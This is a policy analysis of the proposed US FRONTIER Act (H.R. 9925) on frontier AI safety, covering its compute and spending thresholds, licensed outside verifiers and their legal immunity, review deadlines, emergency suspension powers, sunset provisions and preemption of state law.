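Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. According to Mondaq, it would have placed its main duties on developers of models above 10^26 operations with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same figures as SB 53. The draft was 269 pages long and also covered fraud, education and jobs, so as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Its sponsors therefore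 split it up, and the safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, keeps the compute threshold but replaces the revenue threshold with two tiers based on both revenue and spending. The financial figures are totals over the previous 36 months, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
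|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Public report with each new or substantially modified model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
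| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation, with a report at least every six months |

A threshold that counts spending covers companies that SB 53 treats lightly. A laboratory with yearly revenue of $300 million and spending of $2 billion falls below California's revenue threshold but would be a large developer under the federal bill. The bill counts spending regardless of how the company records it for accounting or tax, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by relabelling research. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin said that tying coverage to AI investment would spare start-ups.

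But requiring both revenue and spending leaves a gap. A laboratory that has raised $8 billion from investors and sells nothing would stay in the lowest tier, no matter how much it spent on training. It would not need a framework, an audit or summaries of internal risks, even if it used a very capable model internally for years. Joining the two conditions with "or" would close the gap, but it would also bring in any frontier developer with modest sales, however little it spent. It would be better to drop the revenue condition from the middle tier.

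The trigger contains no capability test, rebuttal or designation. A video company that trained a harmless model with 2 × 10^26 operations and met the financial conditions would have to write a framework and pay for audits every year. The hypothetical open-weight model would again not be covered. Capability matters only after compute and money have determined who must comply. The developer must then set risk thresholds and use them to judge whether its models could cause a catastrophe.

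### Auditors and what they should judge

The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act, like the one in Illinois, checks whether a company has followed its own framework. The largest developers must also hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to judge whether their framework and safeguards are good enough. This addresses the main weakness of letting companies write their own rules, which is that a developer could pass every audit by following a poor framework.

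The bill defines safeguards as good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster. The expected loss is

0.01 × $1,000 billion = $10 billion.

The model passes if the developer can show $20 billion in expected benefits, but the same risk is unacceptable if the benefits are only $5 billion. This standard is much more permissive than a fixed limit on the probability of disaster, and it gives companies a reason to forecast benefits optimistically. The people who gain from the model may also be different from those it harms.

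Auditing methods may not yet be reliable enough for this task. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. In their view, current practice reaches the lowest level at best, and the second is a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. A favourable report would therefore depend heavily on the company's honesty.

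The developer also hires the verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to please its client. The bill requires proof of independence from the industry, lets officials revoke a licence, and orders a yearly report on whether the market is competitive and independent. Brundage and colleagues would go further, with cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and new ways to pay for audits. A levy on developers could fund the work, and the regulator could assign the auditors.

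A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This encourages careful work, but may also lead verifiers to recommend every precaution they can think of. The developer must respond to the recommendations within 14 days. The bill's penalties expressly cover failures such as refusing access or misleading officials, but not rejecting the verifier's advice.

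The assessments could also start late. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once it licensed the first verifier with capacity to take on the largest developers, they would have up to a year to hire one. If no qualified organisation applied for a licence, the duty to hire a verifier would never begin. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promoted this model of verification, supports the bill.

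To attract auditors, the sponsors offer them protection from lawsuits. If a frontier model causes a catastrophe, nobody can sue the licensed auditor that assessed it, except for death or serious injury that the auditor caused through wilful misconduct. The claimant must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost a $2 billion factory could not sue the auditor, even if the auditor had been reckless.

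Some legal protection for auditors makes sense, because one lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster could bankrupt a small auditor, and few would take the work without it. But the immunity requires only that the auditor held a licence at the time of the assessment. Brundage and colleagues recommend narrower protection that covers only auditors who follow established best practices and doesn't leave victims without a remedy. This condition would keep some pressure on auditors to do the work well.

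Legislators can also protect companies that follow existing rules, as Colorado did for insurers that comply with state rules on algorithms. This prevents duplicate paperwork and rewards companies for following a known standard. However, a protected company has less reason to fix a danger that the standard overlooks. The FRONTIER Act gives developers no comparable immunity from lawsuits over harm their models cause.

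### Reviews that end in release by default

A review with no deadline can delay a harmless model indefinitely. De Mooy proposes a maximum period after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it. Officials would have to choose from a fixed set of outcomes:

- release
- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence
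- restriction under a named law.

They would also have to explain the decision in writing, and the developer could appeal to a different authority.

Executive Order 14409 sets a 30-day limit, but De Mooy points out that the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 left basic questions unanswered, including when the period starts, what justifies an extension and what happens when it expires. Developers can't plan a launch around the limit if they don't know when the 30 days begin.

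Default release may let a dangerous model onto the market because officials run out of time to test it. Suppose an agency has two testing teams, each of which needs 20 days per model, and five developers submit models in the same week. Each team can finish one model within 30 days, so the other three go on sale untested. If the agency could pause the deadline while waiting for information from a developer, it could keep asking questions to gain time. A single extension of fixed length, with published reasons, would limit both problems. For open-weight models, a legislature might reasonably require a completed test before release, because a mistaken release would be permanent.

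Default release also requires a legal power that works quickly in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, internal use or deployment if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could carry up to ten years in prison.

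The expiry dates require the government to justify each extension, but a developer could still suffer large losses before getting an independent hearing. It could request an administrative hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would have another 30 days to decide. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. A mistaken order could therefore keep a model off the market for more than six weeks without ordinary court review. By comparison, Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days in June.

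The bill would also stop federal officials from using other laws to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Such decisions would be more predictable, since the government would have to state its reasons and tell Congress within three days. The bill might not prevent another directive like the one in June, because an administration could instead cite foreign access to the technology to justify an export restriction.

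### Revising definitions and letting laws expire

Scheduled reviews are meant to keep a threshold up to date, but their value depends on what the reviewer can change and whether it acts. California's reviewer can only recommend changes, while the European Commission has the power to make them but hadn't used it by July 2026.

The FRONTIER Act would require a review at least every two years, and the responsible official could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Under the bill, the thresholds should cover the developers and models that present catastrophic risk and should reflect gains in algorithmic efficiency. Such gains are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold, but the official would have no power to cover smaller models even if they had become dangerous.

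A power to raise the threshold but not lower it protects companies from an agency that wants to expand its jurisdiction. Congress could keep some of that protection and still let the agency respond, for example by letting it set a lower threshold that expires after a year unless Congress confirms it.

An expiry date for the whole law forces legislators to decide whether it has worked. Under the June draft, the audit and transparency duties would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft's restrictions on state law would have ended at the same time, returning those powers to the states. But good rules also end if Congress is too busy or divided to renew them, which is a serious risk given how hard Congress has found it to pass any AI law.

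Three years may also be too short to show whether the rules work. If licensing and hiring the first auditors took 18 months, the largest developers would go through only three six-monthly assessments before the law expired. Few organisations would train specialist staff for a market that might disappear so soon. Starting the three-year period when the first audit is completed would give Congress more evidence and auditors more reason to invest.

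### State law and the bill's prospects

The June draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models, but still let them regulate how people use AI. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze, Broadband Breakfast reported. They feared that technology companies would use it in court to get state laws struck down. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

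The FRONTIER Act would preempt (override) state law on only three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect children and apply general laws. But the preemption clause has no expiry date. Keith reported that at a panel on 1 December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit comes from the June draft, so his objection applies even more strongly to this bill, which has no time limit.

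The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause targets laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. The clause may reach further, because its bar on state incident reporting covers incidents involving any "AI model" and its definition of a developer has no compute threshold. A state might therefore be unable to make the developer of the invented open-weight model report a theft or a cyberattack, even though federal law would not require a report either. Congress could avoid this by overriding state duties only for developers that have the matching federal duty.

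On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a different solution, in which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This would let states respond to dangers that the federal law misses, but somebody would have to decide which laws are more protective. A state law might require incident reports within 48 hours, sooner than the federal law does, but impose smaller fines. Comparing the laws duty by duty would be easier than comparing them as a whole.

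Industry groups want one set of rules for the whole country. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, estimated in 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the association's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of what a few similar frontier laws would cost.

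The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees when its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to chair Energy and Commerce, the main committee, in January, according to Keith's *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (2026).

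In early December 2026, the bill had not become law, and Trahan was rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Her office had not released the full text by the end of November. If Congress does not pass the current bill before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.
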